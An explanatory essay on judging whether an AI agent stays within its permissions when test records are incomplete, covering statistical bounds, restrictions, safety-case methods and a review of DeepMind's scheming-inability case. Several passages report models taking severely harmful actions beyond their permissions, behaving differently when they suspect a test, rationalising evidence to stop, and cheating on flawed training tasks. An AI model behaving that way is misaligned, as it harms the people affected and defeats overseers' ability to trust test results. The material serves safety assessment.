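Test items can leak between the first test and the second. If a developer or researcher publishes a test, later models may be trained on it and learn the expected answer. Anthropic has released the full Claude Mythos 5 transcript for others to study, which is useful but probably makes that exact scenario a less reliable test of future models. The company also now trains models on deliberately impossible tasks and rewards them only for accepting failure. A model could do well on a similar test because it has learned that kind of exercise, so an assessor should prefer tasks that the developer has kept out of training.

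Most of these problems are worse for checking an old result than for supporting a claim. The developer would need the original model, harness and tasks to find out whether the zero in the summary table was correct. It needs only a good test to show that the released agent stays within its permissions, and that test may differ from the old one as long as the conditions resemble real use.

A model that recognises the test is a problem for either purpose. The usual concern is that it will behave better when it thinks it is being tested, so a clean result is weak evidence of how it behaves in use. More runs don't solve this, because a model that recognises all 59 new tests and behaves well for that reason could do the same in 5,900.

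Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse. In 2026 Anthropic rebuilt the capture-the-flag incidents as a simulation, and Claude Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. In 76% of those harmful runs the model thought the whole environment was simulated, and in the other 24% it thought the infrastructure was real but the people were bots or actors. This time the model was right that the situation was fake, so Anthropic couldn't tell how often it would have done the same things to real people.

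Models also mistake reality for a test. During the incident, when Claude Mythos 5 was on the real internet, it clearly recognised a piece of incoming evidence as real in about 1% of its actions. Anthropic later showed the same evidence, one item at a time, to separate copies of the model, which judged 79% of it to come from real systems. Searching an agent's transcripts for remarks about being tested therefore can't settle whether it recognised a test, because what a model writes about this depends on what it has been doing and who it thinks will read the answer. Claude Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 27% of its answers when Anthropic described the question as a private note, against 13% otherwise.

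The assessor can instead vary the clues about whether the agent is being tested and see whether its behaviour changes. Anthropic did this in replays from the point where Claude Mythos 5 was about to commit to its attack. When evidence that the target was real was added, the share of replays in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the rate of actions outside the test environment stayed at about 45%. Only an unmistakable statement that the system was on the public internet stopped the model from publishing its package by the original route. In the 600-run example, the developer could run half of the new tests in an obvious test environment and half in a close copy of a customer's system. A large difference in behaviour would show that the test setting affected the agent, but a small one might only mean that the agent had recognised both as tests.

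### When results from an older checkpoint still count

The 100 runs on the earlier checkpoint would also close the gap, but only if the released agent is no more likely to exceed its permissions than the earlier one. Anthropic's comparisons suggest this is not a safe assumption.

The company built a simplified simulation of the attack on Hugging Face. None of its production models, including Claude Opus 4.8, carried out the attack, but a variant of Opus 4.8 did so in 38% of runs. The difference was that the company had deliberately given the variant extra training on flawed tasks that let a model score well by cheating. An ordinary update would rarely change a model so much, but the experiment shows that a clean record for one version can be useless as evidence about another with almost the same name.

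Changes during normal training can also be large. Anthropic measured "biased reasoning", in which a model explains away evidence that it should stop, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10. It tested each checkpoint in 60 simulated runs. Claude Opus 5 averaged about 4.4 early in one stage of training, 1.9 midway and 1.7 near the end. The midway results would have been a fair guide to the late checkpoint's average, but the early results would have greatly overstated it. Even the late checkpoints produced a few high scores, and a claim about 1% of runs depends on those rare cases.

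Later versions are not always safer either. Anthropic trained two versions of Claude Mythos 5, one with tasks meant to teach the model to respect limits and one without. The second did slightly worse on the alignment tests of the time, but the difference was within the variation Anthropic had seen between earlier training runs. Staff found the second version more usable, and the company released it. Anthropic now thinks leaving those tasks out was a mistake and likely contributed to the model's unusually bad behaviour. A developer who compares two checkpoints using a few hundred runs can miss a difference in the same way.

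A direct comparison is unattractive for the 600-run agent. If the developer ran the same 100 tasks on the released version and again saw no violation, each version's violation rate would have an upper bound of about 3%, and the released version's rate could still be several times higher. The 100 new runs would also bring the released agent's usable total to 340, so the developer would no longer need the old ones.

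The old runs are worth arguing for only if the developer can explain why the update couldn't affect permissions. The explanation is strongest if the model and its instructions are the same and the update changed only something like the format of the agent's reports. The developer would need a record of exactly what changed, and the assessor should still ask for some new runs to check the explanation. If the update involved any further training of the model, the developer would do better to leave out the 100 old runs and carry out the 59 new ones.

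## The view that the uncertainty should be bounded and the system's use restricted

A developer can't always run 59 more tests. The provider may have withdrawn the model, or a customer may already depend on the agent and need a decision this week. Some assessors would then accept the gap if the agent would still be safe enough given the worst results that the missing records could plausibly contain. If it wouldn't be, the developer can limit the agent to uses that the surviving records support, much as a pipeline operator without a test record may lower the pressure.

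### How many hidden violations the claim can survive

The tipping point is the smallest number of hidden failures among the unverified tests that would overturn the conclusion. Statisticians do similar calculations for clinical trials, asking how badly the patients who dropped out would have had to fare to reverse the result. For the 600-run agent, the assessor needs the upper bound on the violation rate after x violations in n runs. This is the value of p at which the chance of x or fewer violations has shrunk to 5%:

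Σ (k = 0 to x) C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k) = 0.05

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. When x = 0, this is the equation used earlier for clean runs.

| Runs counted | Bound with no hidden violation | With one | With two | Tipping point for the 1% claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 600 | 0.50% | 0.79% | 1.05% | Two |
| The 440 documented on the released model | 0.68% | 1.07% | 1.42% | One |

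The 440 runs are the 240 with transcripts and the 200 in the summary table. The table reports zero violations, and the claim would fail if there had been even one. One violation in 200 runs is a rate of 0.5%, so the assessor has to trust that the unverified runs had a lower violation rate than the claim requires.

The surviving transcripts don't justify that trust, because on their own they can't rule out a violation rate of 1.24%. At that rate, the 200 runs would include at least one violation about 92% of the time. The assessor would need some other reason to believe that those runs had none.

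Counting all 600 runs assumes that the older checkpoint behaves like the released agent and that the 60 runs in the staff message took place. A run that never happened is less damaging than a hidden violation, because it only reduces the sample size. If there were no violations, 301 of the 600 runs could be fictitious and the remaining 299 would still support the claim. With one violation, the claim needs 473 runs, so only 127 could be fictitious. Leaving out either the 60 doubtful runs or the 100 older ones still means that two violations would be needed to defeat the claim, but leaving out both means that one would be enough.

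The calculation can't account for test runs that the developer never mentioned, or show whether the developer lost some records because of what was in them.

A weaker claim would be much more robust. If the customer could accept a violation rate of 2%, the tipping point for the 440 runs would rise from one to four. The 240 transcripts would support that claim even without the table.

The developer could also keep the expected harm the same by reducing use. Suppose it planned 1,000 runs a month and accepted the 1% claim, which allows an average of ten violations. At 1.24%, a cap of about 800 runs gives the same average. The cap lowers the expected number of violations, but it doesn't make any single run safer or limit the damage one violation can do.

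### Systems older than their safety standards

Engineers often have to judge old systems whose records fall short of modern requirements. Most process plants date from before 1998, when IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, was first published. The 61508 Association's *Guidance for the Management of Legacy Safety Systems* (2011) advises British companies to review the surviving design information and operating records, and then justify keeping, modifying or replacing the system. Under the guidance, they need not replace a system merely because a new standard exists, or write all the documents that the standard would once have required.

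The association thinks that applying the whole standard retrospectively would take scarce experts away from work that reduces risk more. It wants a more rigorous review, based on numerical targets, where a failure could have severe consequences.

Such a review produces a retrospective safety case, an argument that starts from the system as it is today. Engineers can prove mathematically that the control logic of old railway signalling satisfies a set of safety rules, although they may have to work out what its designers originally required. Nobody can do this for a large language model, but a developer may be able to do it for the much simpler software that controls which files the model can open.

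Companies can also argue from service history, the record of a system's past operation. Under IEC 61508, some components qualify as "proven in use" if documents show that the functions the new system needs have had a low enough rate of dangerous failures in similar conditions. Applicants using DO-178C, the guidance for software in civil aircraft, similarly have to show how long the software ran, whether it changed, how closely the old environment matches the new one and how reliably people reported problems.

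In *Justifying the use of software of uncertain pedigree*, Bishop, Bloomfield and Froome apply this thinking to bought-in software whose development records the buyer may never see. They recommend an "evidence profile" of each component's tests, analyses and field experience. If the profile contains too little evidence, the buyer can produce more or build defences around the component. One defence is a wrapper, an interface that blocks features the buyer doesn't need. Another is an external interlock, a separate device that limits the consequences of a failure.

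One example is DUST-EXPERT, a program that advises industry on explosive dusts. It relied on Microsoft Windows and several other commercial products. The main evidence for these was a large user base and the supplier's track record. DUST-EXPERT's developers compensated with acceptance tests, statistical tests and a design that let users see whether the program had corrupted their input. The target was modest, between one dangerous result in 100 consultations and one in 1,000.

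Field experience also supports a calculation that Bishop and Bloomfield published in 1996. Suppose a program starts with N faults, and its maintainers remove each fault the first time it causes a failure. A fault that causes failures at rate λ remains after t hours of use with probability e^(−λt), so it contributes λe^(−λt) to the expected failure rate. This contribution is largest when λ = 1/t, because maintainers have probably found the more active faults already and the less active ones rarely matter. Each fault therefore contributes at most 1/(e·t), where e is about 2.718, and the whole program's failure rate is at most N/(e·t). If each fault causes d failures before someone fixes it, the mean time to failure is at least:

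e · t / (N · d)

With 20 faults and 10,000 hours of use, the formula guarantees about 1,360 hours between failures if maintainers fix each fault the first time it causes a failure, but only 270 if they need five failures to find it. New functions bring new faults that have had little use to expose them. If an upgrade adds five faults, then after 100 hours of use the formula can guarantee at most about 54 hours between failures, whatever the program's earlier history.

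The formula doesn't apply directly to AI agents, because nobody can count the faults in a language model, and a developer who retrains the model to correct one behaviour may also change others. But an upgrade has a similar effect, since a retrained model has little service history of its own.

### Operating records can have gaps too

Service history can replace a missing test record only if somebody noticed and recorded the failures. Bishop and colleagues list good fault reporting among the conditions for expecting bought-in software to be reliable. Suppose 10,000 customer runs of the agent produce no complaints. If customers would have noticed and reported every violation, the upper bound on the violation rate is about 0.03%. The bound rises to about 0.3% if they would have reported one in ten, and to about 3% if they would have reported one in a hundred. Customers may well not notice that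 an agent has opened a file it shouldn't have.

Even a perfect record of failure-free operation is weaker evidence of reliability than one might expect. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) considers a program that fails at random at an unknown constant rate λ and has run for t₀ hours without failing. It models an assessor who begins with no idea of the rate and treats every value of λ as equally likely.

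At rate λ, the chance of t₀ hours without failure is e^(−λt₀). After the test, the assessor's belief about λ therefore has the density t₀e^(−λt₀), where the factor t₀ makes the total probability 1. The chance of surviving t more hours at a given rate is e^(−λt). Averaging this over the assessor's belief gives:

∫₀^∞ e^(−λt) · t₀e^(−λt₀) dλ = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the result is one half, so a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has only an even chance of running another 1,000 without failing. For an even chance of a billion failure-free hours, the assessor would first have to observe a billion, which would take about 114,000 years on one machine.

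For separate runs, the equivalent formula is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1), where n is the number of clean runs so far and m is the number still to come. Even if all 600 of the agent's runs were sound, it would have about a 50% chance of completing the next 600 without a violation and a 9% chance of completing the next 6,000. The 1% claim could still be true, because an agent with a violation rate of 0.1% satisfies it but has about a 45% chance of at least one violation in 600 runs.

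Littlewood and Strigini admitted that treating every failure rate as equally likely is rather unrealistic. But starting with a more optimistic belief doesn't make the test more informative. In one of their examples, an assessor wants to conclude, after a test of only 1,000 hours, that a program has an even chance of running for a million hours without failing. The assessor must believe before the test that the chance is about 46%. Nearly all the final confidence comes from this initial belief, which needs evidence of its own.

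In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject and denied ever having set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can prove. Faster computers had made much longer tests feasible, so the trustworthiness of the test harness and the scoring became a more important limit. The same is true of AI agents. A developer can run a million simulated tasks overnight, but a scorer that misses one kind of violation will miss it every time.

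### The worst belief that fits the evidence

Ordinary Bayesian inference requires a full prior, which specifies how likely each possible violation rate was before the tests. Few assessors could defend such a prior. *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* (Strigini and Povyakalo, 2013) points out that people judge probabilities well mainly when they make many predictions and soon learn the results, as weather forecasters and bookmakers do. Assessors of critical software rarely get such feedback.

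In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor asserts only what the evidence supports instead of specifying a full prior. The method then finds the prior that fits those assertions and gives the lowest confidence in the claim.

Suppose the assessor of the 600-run agent is willing to assert, with confidence a, that its violation rate is at most 0.2%. The evidence might be the record of very similar agents. The least favourable prior then has two parts:

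- With probability a, the rate is exactly 0.2%. This makes a clean record as unlikely as possible for an agent that good.
- With probability 1 − a, the rate is just above 1%. The claim is then false, but a clean record is as likely as it can be when the claim is false.

For the case without failures, Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, derive a lower limit of this form. Applied to the agent, the assessor's confidence in the 1% claim after n clean runs is at least:

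a(0.998)^n / [a(0.998)^n + (1 − a)(0.99)^n]

| Initial confidence in a rate of at most 0.2% | After 240 clean runs | After 440 | After 600 | Clean runs needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 43% | 79% | 93% | 639 |
| 50% | 87% | 97% | 99% | 366 |
| 90% | 98% | 99.7% | 99.9% | 93 |

An assessor who starts at 90% confidence can accept the claim on the 240 transcripts alone, while one who starts at 10% wouldn't reach 95% even if all 600 runs were sound. The method therefore replaces an argument about missing records with one about the initial confidence, which is an improvement only if the assessor can justify that confidence. If the assessor asserts only 50% confidence in the 1% claim and nothing about lower rates, the worst-case confidence stays at 50% however many clean runs follow. This is because the true rate could be just below or just above 1%, and clean runs would be about equally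 likely in either case.

This caution greatly increases the number of failure-free uses required. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, calculate how many uses without failure would justify 99% confidence that the next 46 will also succeed. An assessor who treats all failure rates as equally likely needs 4,602, while one who assigns the same probabilities to three broad ranges of failure rates, but assumes nothing more, needs 46,861.

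A hidden violation lowers confidence far more under this method than the tipping-point table suggests. For the assessor with 50% initial confidence and 440 runs, one violation among those runs reduces the worst-case confidence from 97% to zero. This is because the assessor's assertion allows that a good agent may never commit violations, and in that case a single violation proves that this agent isn't a good one. If the assessor can also assert that no agent of this kind has a violation rate below one in 10,000, the confidence falls to about 44% instead.

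Details missing from failure records can also make an apparently cautious calculation too optimistic. In Salako and Muhammad's paper on vehicles, a safety monitor can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a real danger. The distinction makes no difference to the calculation when there are no failures. But after one failure following some 900 billion correct decisions, a calculation that accounts for the type of failure requires about 10 trillion more correct decisions to restore 95% confidence. Calculations that ignore the type require roughly a thousandth of that. Good software might almost never fail in one of the two ways, so seeing that failure can reduce confidence much more than seeing a failure of unspecified type. For an agent, a log entry labelled only "violation" could refer to opening a harmless page or to deleting the backups.

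The least favourable prior also depends on the claim. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) shows that if assessors reuse the worst prior for one claim to evaluate another, any error will be optimistic. These calculations all assume that runs are independent. When Salako and Muhammad allow for doubt about independence, worst-case confidence rises as clean runs accumulate but eventually falls towards zero, because a very long clean stretch may only mean that conditions stayed easy.

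### Restrictions for an AI agent

A developer who can't improve the evidence can still restrict what the agent is able to do. The main options limit different parts of the risk, and each needs its own records.

| Restriction | What it limits | Records it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer tools | The kinds of violation: an agent without email can't send a file to the wrong person by email | Tests showing that the tool is really disconnected |
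| Lower permissions | The damage from a violation | Tests of the access controls, and logs of refused requests |
| Fewer users or runs | The number of violations, and how many people they affect | A count of runs that the agent can't alter |
| An expiry date | How long people rely on incomplete evidence | The version in use, and every change to it |

A restriction depends less on the agent's behavior when software enforces it than when the agent merely receives an instruction. In Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents, the prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but the connection was open. A company that tells an agent to leave the payroll folder alone still depends on the agent's obedience, which the missing tests were supposed to establish. If the operating system blocks access to the folder, the company depends mainly on the access controls.

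Those controls are easier to assess because they can be simple. Strigini and Povyakalo show how to predict software's reliability from a belief that it has no faults. That belief would be hard to defend for a language model but may be reasonable for a short program that checks permissions. If an assessor is 50% confident that the program has no faults, and it then works correctly for a year, the probability that it will run for another equally busy year without failure is above 80% even in the worst case. With 90% initial confidence, that probability is above 95%.

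Restricting an agent to tested uses doesn't necessarily lower the upper bound on its failure rate. Suppose 180 of the 240 surviving transcripts come from tasks that only required reading files, and 60 from tasks that required changing them. If the company makes the agent read-only, only the 180 reading runs are directly relevant, and the upper bound rises from 1.24% to 1.65%. The restriction may still be sensible, because opening the wrong file usually does less harm than overwriting it, but somebody has to judge whether the milder consequences justify accepting a weaker bound.

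A restriction can be the first stage of a gradual release. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) proposes this for new types of system, with use expanding as evidence of safe operation accumulates. How fast it can expand depends on the assessor's initial belief. An assessor who considered every violation rate equally likely before seeing 240 runs without a violation could allow only 26 runs in the next stage while keeping a 90% chance that none has a violation. If those runs are also clean, the following stage can have 29.

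Expansion at that pace is slow, and a violation is likely before the expansion is complete. Under the same assumptions, the agent has about a 2.4% chance of extending its 240 clean runs to 10,000. Unless the assessor has good reason to be more optimistic, the company should expect violations during the release and allow only uses in which it could tolerate them.

An expiry date gives the developer a reason to repair the record. If the restricted agent does 100 runs a day and the developer keeps every transcript, it will have 299 new runs in three days. A 30-day permission leaves plenty of time to check them. As with any repeated test, the developer should fix the number of runs in advance. The permission should also end as soon as the model, its tools or its instructions change, because otherwise an update on the second day could leave the company using a different agent for the next four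 weeks.

### Frequent updates and rare disasters

Tight restrictions can prevent a developer from ever collecting enough evidence to lift them. If a company limits the agent to 50 runs a month, 299 clean runs take six months. If the developer updates the model every month, no version will complete 299 runs. Makers of self-driving cars have a similar problem. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, think repeating full-scale road tests before every periodic software update would probably be too expensive. They suggest starting with a reasonable, evidence-based expectation of safety and using operating data to increase confidence in it.

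Confidence in one version of a system may not carry over to the next, even when the new version is certainly no worse. Suppose an assessor thinks the old agent is equally likely to have a violation rate of 0.2% or 5%. After 240 clean runs, the assessor can be more than 99.99% confident that the rate is below 1%. Now suppose an update would reduce a 5% rate to 1.1% but leave a 0.2% rate unchanged. If the assessor starts again with even odds between 0.2% and 1.1%, and the new agent completes 240 clean runs, confidence that its rate is below 1% reaches only about 90%. This is because 240 runs would almost certainly reveal a 5% violation rate, while a 1.1% rate can more easily go undetected. An assessor who still assumed that the new agent's rate was either 0.2% or 5% would be far too confident.

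Rare, severe failures are a more basic problem for this approach than frequent updates, which mainly make it slow and expensive. To show with 95% confidence that an agent deletes a company's only backups in fewer than one run in a million, a developer would need about three million clean runs. If the true rate were that low, restricting use to 1,000 runs would keep the chance of a disaster to about 0.1%. But the 240 transcripts can't rule out a rate thousands of times higher.

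For such failures, doubt about the assessment can matter more than the assessed risk. In a hypothetical example from Strigini (2025), 90% of new, certified airliner models have an accident in at most one flight in ten million, but the other 10% have one in every hundred flights. A passenger who boards a new model, knowing nothing else about it, accepts a risk of about one in a thousand, almost all of it from the chance that the certification was wrong. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, by Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, cites the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as reminders that assessments made before operation can be badly wrong.

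A tipping point is therefore of little use when a single hidden failure could be a catastrophe. Limiting the number of users and setting an expiry date reduce the agent's opportunities to cause one, but nobody can calculate by how much from a few hundred runs. The restriction most likely to work is one that removes the agent's ability to do the damage, such as storing the backups where its account can't delete them. The company can test that in minutes by trying to delete a dummy backup from the agent's account, and can interpret the result without the 360 unverified runs.

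## The view that assessors should weigh each gap within the whole argument

Some safety engineers would assess every gap by asking which claim it affects, how much of the safety case depends on that claim, and what other evidence supports the claim. For example, once a company's backups are out of an agent's reach, missing tests no longer matter to the claim that the agent can't destroy the backups, but they still matter to the claim that it exceeds its permissions in at most 1% of runs.

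The same gap can then be serious in one safety case and trivial in another. Assessors who rely only on the 240 documented runs can't rule out that the agent attempts a violation in up to 1.24% of runs. If a control outside the model stops at least one in five attempts, at most about 0.99% of runs would end in a completed violation. A developer whose claim was about completed violations would then not need the other 360 runs. It would need good evidence that the control stops the kinds of violation this agent attempts, but it could get that evidence without the old transcripts.

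### Assurance deficits

In *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments*, Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues define an "assurance deficit" as any gap in knowledge that prevents total confidence in a safety claim. A lost transcript or an unchecked scorer creates one. They note that software tests can mislead if, for example, someone accidentally tests the wrong version or the results are corrupted between collection and analysis.

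Hawkins and colleagues would split a safety case into two linked arguments. The safety argument covers only how the developer controls the system's hazards, and the confidence argument gives the reasons to believe each step of it. For example, "the agent exceeds its permissions in at most 1% of runs" belongs in the safety argument, and "the summary table accurately records 200 runs" belongs in the confidence argument. They say that mixing the two tends to produce a rambling argument whose weak points are easy to overlook.

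The confidence argument has to show that each piece of evidence is trustworthy and appropriate to the claim. The trustworthiness of the summary table is in doubt, as is the appropriateness of the runs on the older checkpoint. Hawkins and colleagues think appropriateness is generally harder to argue than trustworthiness.

Assessors can also use an assurance deficit to decide where to look for problems. If nobody has analysed whether a piece of code contains an infinite loop, the assessor should ask how likely it is that an analysis would find one. For the summary table, the equivalent question is how likely it is that the lost transcripts would show a violation.

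Developers can reduce a deficit by changing the system's design, restricting its use, adding an independent source of evidence or strengthening the evidence they have. Under this approach, a developer could therefore repeat the missing tests or limit the agent's permissions, depending on what the argument needs.

No developer can remove every deficit, and Hawkins and colleagues say the effort spent trying should reflect the risk. Their template lets a developer leave a deficit in place by arguing either that adverse evidence probably doesn't exist or that the safety argument barely depends on what is missing. In their example of an insulin pump, a word processor might have corrupted the design document, but nobody has reported such a fault in the word processor, and tests of the finished pump would expose a wrong document anyway. Accepting the first argument alone seems too lenient when a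 claim depends heavily on the missing evidence, because the claim would then rest on somebody's opinion that the evidence would have been favourable.

### Defeaters and residual doubts

*Assurance 2.0* (2020), by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, introduced a method in which developers write up such gaps as objections, called defeaters. A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step in the argument. The developer records each one in the safety case next to whatever it challenges, then tries to answer it.

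The developer can stop when confidence in the case is "indefeasible". In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) use this term to mean that the developer has examined every credible doubt and is confident that no remaining doubt could change the decision. The case can still contain residual doubts, which are defeaters that the developer couldn't resolve but whose risks it has assessed and openly accepted.

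Assurance 2.0 requires the conclusion of each step in an argument to be true whenever all its supporting claims are true. If the claims only suggest the conclusion, either the step is wrong or a supporting claim is missing. Suppose a developer argues that the agent will keep to its permissions in use because it did so in 600 test runs. The conclusion doesn't follow unless the test tasks resembled real use, so the developer has to add that claim to the case, where an assessor can challenge it.

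Evidence enters the argument in two stages, which Bloomfield and Rushby call "something measured" and "something useful". In the agent's case, the measurement is that 200 runs contained no violation, and the useful claim is that the released agent rarely commits one. The missing transcripts cast doubt on the measurement. The measurement may be sound for the 100 older runs, but the step to the useful claim is doubtful because the agent has since changed.

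Assessors review the developer's case but don't rebuild it. They can also commission their own analyses and write a judgement of the case, called a sentencing statement.

Bloomfield and Rushby's standard is hard for AI developers to meet because it requires near-complete understanding of how a system works and what its hazards are. They had conventional systems in mind, such as flight controls and nuclear power plants, and nobody understands a large language model that well. Even if every test record had survived, an honest safety case for one would probably contain large residual doubts unless it relied mainly on simpler controls around the model.

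### Taking the 200 summary-only runs through the method

The developer begins by writing the defeater in terms specific enough to investigate, such as "The 200 runs may have included a violation that the summary table doesn't show," rather than "The records are poor." A violation could be missing from the table for several reasons, which call for different evidence.

| How the zero could be wrong | Evidence that could help | What would remain in doubt |
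|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 200 runs took place | Computing bills | What the agent did |
| The scorer missed a violation | A trial of the scorer on transcripts with planted violations | Whether the testers used that scorer on these runs |
| Somebody entered zero without scoring the runs | The scorer's original output files | Whether the scorer was right |
| Any of these | The file server's own log of what the agent opened and changed | Violations that involve no files, such as an unauthorised email |

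The trial of the scorer needs planted violations because the 240 surviving transcripts contain no known ones. A scorer that marked every transcript as clean would get all 240 right. The developer could write violations into copies of 60 transcripts and run the scorer on them. If it caught all 60, its miss rate for violations like these would be at most about 4.9%, at 95% confidence. Real violations may be harder to spot than planted ones.

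If the file server's log covers all 200 runs and shows nothing unauthorised, the developer can mark the defeater as resolved, at least for violations that involve files. The released agent then has 440 usable runs, and the upper bound on its violation rate falls to 0.68%.

If no such log exists, the developer can narrow the claim to what the 240 transcripts support. It could claim a rate of at most 1.3% instead of 1%, or keep the 1% and claim 91% confidence instead of 95%. The change affects every claim that relied on the old figure. If the developer had argued that its staff could find and reverse 10 violations in every 1,000 runs, it would now have to show that they could find and reverse 13.

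The developer might prefer to keep the 1% claim and record the doubt as residual, because the argument barely depends on the table. The claim needs only 299 runs, and 400 remain without these 200. But the developer could say the same about the 100 runs on the older checkpoint and the 60 in the staff message, and excluding all three groups leaves only 240 runs, so the claim fails. Hawkins and colleagues warn that a shortfall in one part of a case may be acceptable only because of evidence elsewhere, so somebody has to check the confidence argument as a whole.

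The developer could instead argue that a hidden violation is unlikely. Too few transcripts survive to show that, so nobody should accept this doubt for the 1% claim yet. If the developer adds 59 clean runs with full transcripts, the claim no longer needs the table. The doubt can then stay on file as residual, with that explanation, even though nobody has learned more about the original 200 runs.

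### How strongly a result supports a claim

To judge whether evidence is strong enough, Assurance 2.0 uses confirmation measures. These ask how much more expected the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The simplest is the likelihood ratio:

probability of the evidence if the claim is true / probability of the evidence if the claim is false

A ratio of 1 means the evidence gives no support either way. To calculate the ratio for the agent, the assessor has to choose violation rates, for example 0.2% for an agent that satisfies the claim and 2% for one that doesn't. The better agent would complete 240 runs without a violation about 62% of the time, and the worse one about 0.8% of the time. The better agent is therefore about 79 times as likely to produce 240 transcripts with no violations.

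The summary table is different because somebody might have entered a zero whatever happened in the runs. If r is the chance of that, the ratio for the table is:

[r + (1 − r)(0.998)^200] / [r + (1 − r)(0.98)^200]

| Chance that the table would show zero regardless | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
| 0% | 38 |
| 1% | 25 |
| 10% | 6 |
| 50% | 1.6 |
| 100% | 1 |

Even a 10% chance, r, that a zero is meaningless removes most of the table's value. Using r to give partial credit is better than counting each unverified run as some fraction of a documented one, because an assessor can investigate r. For example, a good result in the scorer trial would lower r, though somebody would still have to estimate it.

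The ratio isn't the probability that the claim is true, which also depends on what the assessor believed beforehand. An assessor who initially thought the 2% agent 100 times more likely than the 0.2% agent would still think the 2% agent slightly more likely after reading all 240 transcripts.

### An outside review of DeepMind's safety case

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* shows what happens when assessors apply Assurance 2.0 with much of the supporting material missing. Six reviewers each worked about one day a week for three months, or four person-months in total. Google DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end, but the reviewers otherwise relied on published documents. Bloomfield was one of the reviewers, so the review is more a demonstration of his method than an independent test of it.

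DeepMind argued that to cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, meaning knowledge of its own circumstances and how to use it. DeepMind then used test results to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities. The reviewers praised the clarity of the argument and DeepMind's decision to publish its tests. But they couldn't find several documents they would expect with a safety case in an established industry, and wrote their own versions of some of them.

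| What the reviewers couldn't find | How they filled in for it |
|---|---|
| A definition of "severe harm" | They set a threshold of $1 billion in losses, 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from one incident |
| A description of the whole system | They drew up a model with 11 components, including tools, memory, monitors and the people in charge |
| A structured analysis of hazards (DeepMind described three threats informally) | They worked out four routes to severe harm |
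| An assessment of how critical the system is | They judged it highly critical |
| Targets for reducing risk, and an estimate of the remaining risk | They had no substitute |

These substitutes let the review continue, but they affected its findings. DeepMind claims that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. The reviewers disputed this by citing two accidents in which ordinary oversight had failed. In 2012 faulty software lost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes. In 2024 a bad update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted 8.5 million computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. The Knight Capital loss is less than half of the reviewers' threshold for severe harm. The CrowdStrike outage exceeds that threshold, but it might not meet DeepMind's definition elsewhere of severe harm as incidents that "significantly harm humanity".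 An assessor who supplies a missing definition should therefore check which conclusions depend on it.

The reviewers also had to guess how widely people would use the model. DeepMind's case covered "internal deployment", which could have meant DeepMind alone or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees.

One assessment of Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the test evidence on a five-point scale from strong confirmation to disconfirmation. It found moderate confirmation that the model lacked top human-level stealth on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weak confirmation that it lacked such stealth in real use. The grades for situational awareness followed the same pattern. Nine of the 11 awareness tests depended on the model noticing that it had to change a configuration file, so a model that understood its situation could still fail all nine because it was bad at using tools. Only two of the five stealth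 tests gave meaningful support. Perfect transcripts wouldn't have fixed these problems, because none of them came from lost records.

The grades are not based on numbers. The reviewers thought the probabilities were too subjective and the tests too similar to one another, and their main doubt was whether the results would carry over to real use. The two reviewers who did the grading valued the exercise because it made them examine the evidence from different angles, but they didn't find its outputs directly useful.

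The review lists 20 defeaters, ten of which DeepMind had already raised. DeepMind called its own defeaters important but still expected the safety case to hold in the near future. It didn't estimate the risk from them or explain why that risk was acceptable. For this reason, the reviewers declined to assess overall confidence in the case. They think a confidence assessment is most useful once an argument is logically sound and its authors have dealt with the defeaters.

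These criticisms may be too harsh, because DeepMind may have written the case only as research. The model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro cites it, but DeepMind's safety framework describes the company's approach to misalignment as exploratory. The reviewers applied the standard for a deployment decision, under which an unresolved defeater is a reason not to deploy. In a research paper, it is a good topic for further work. A sentence from DeepMind stating the document's purpose would have changed how much nearly every gap in it matters.

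The reviewers think closer contact could have saved them much of the work. They might then have rejected the case early and asked for the missing documents.

### Problems with putting a number on confidence

A score for the whole argument would help assessors weigh gaps against each other. But Rushby (2015), who favours probabilistic methods, concedes in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* that there is no satisfactory or generally agreed way to assess arguments that fall short of proof.

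*How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a simple approach that counts defeaters and writes the score as x|y, where x is the number resolved and y is the total. The method doesn't define how much confidence each resolved defeater adds. The score is also easy to inflate. A developer could split the doubt about the summary table into separate defeaters for missing runs, a faulty scorer and an invented zero. Resolving two of them would improve the score from 0|1 to 2|3, although the unresolved one would be enough to hide a violation.

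Likelihood ratios avoid this problem but depend heavily on the alternative the assessor chooses. The 240 transcripts gave a ratio of 79 when the worse agent was assumed to have a violation rate of 2%. If its assumed rate is 1.1%, which would also make the claim false, the same transcripts give a ratio of about 9.

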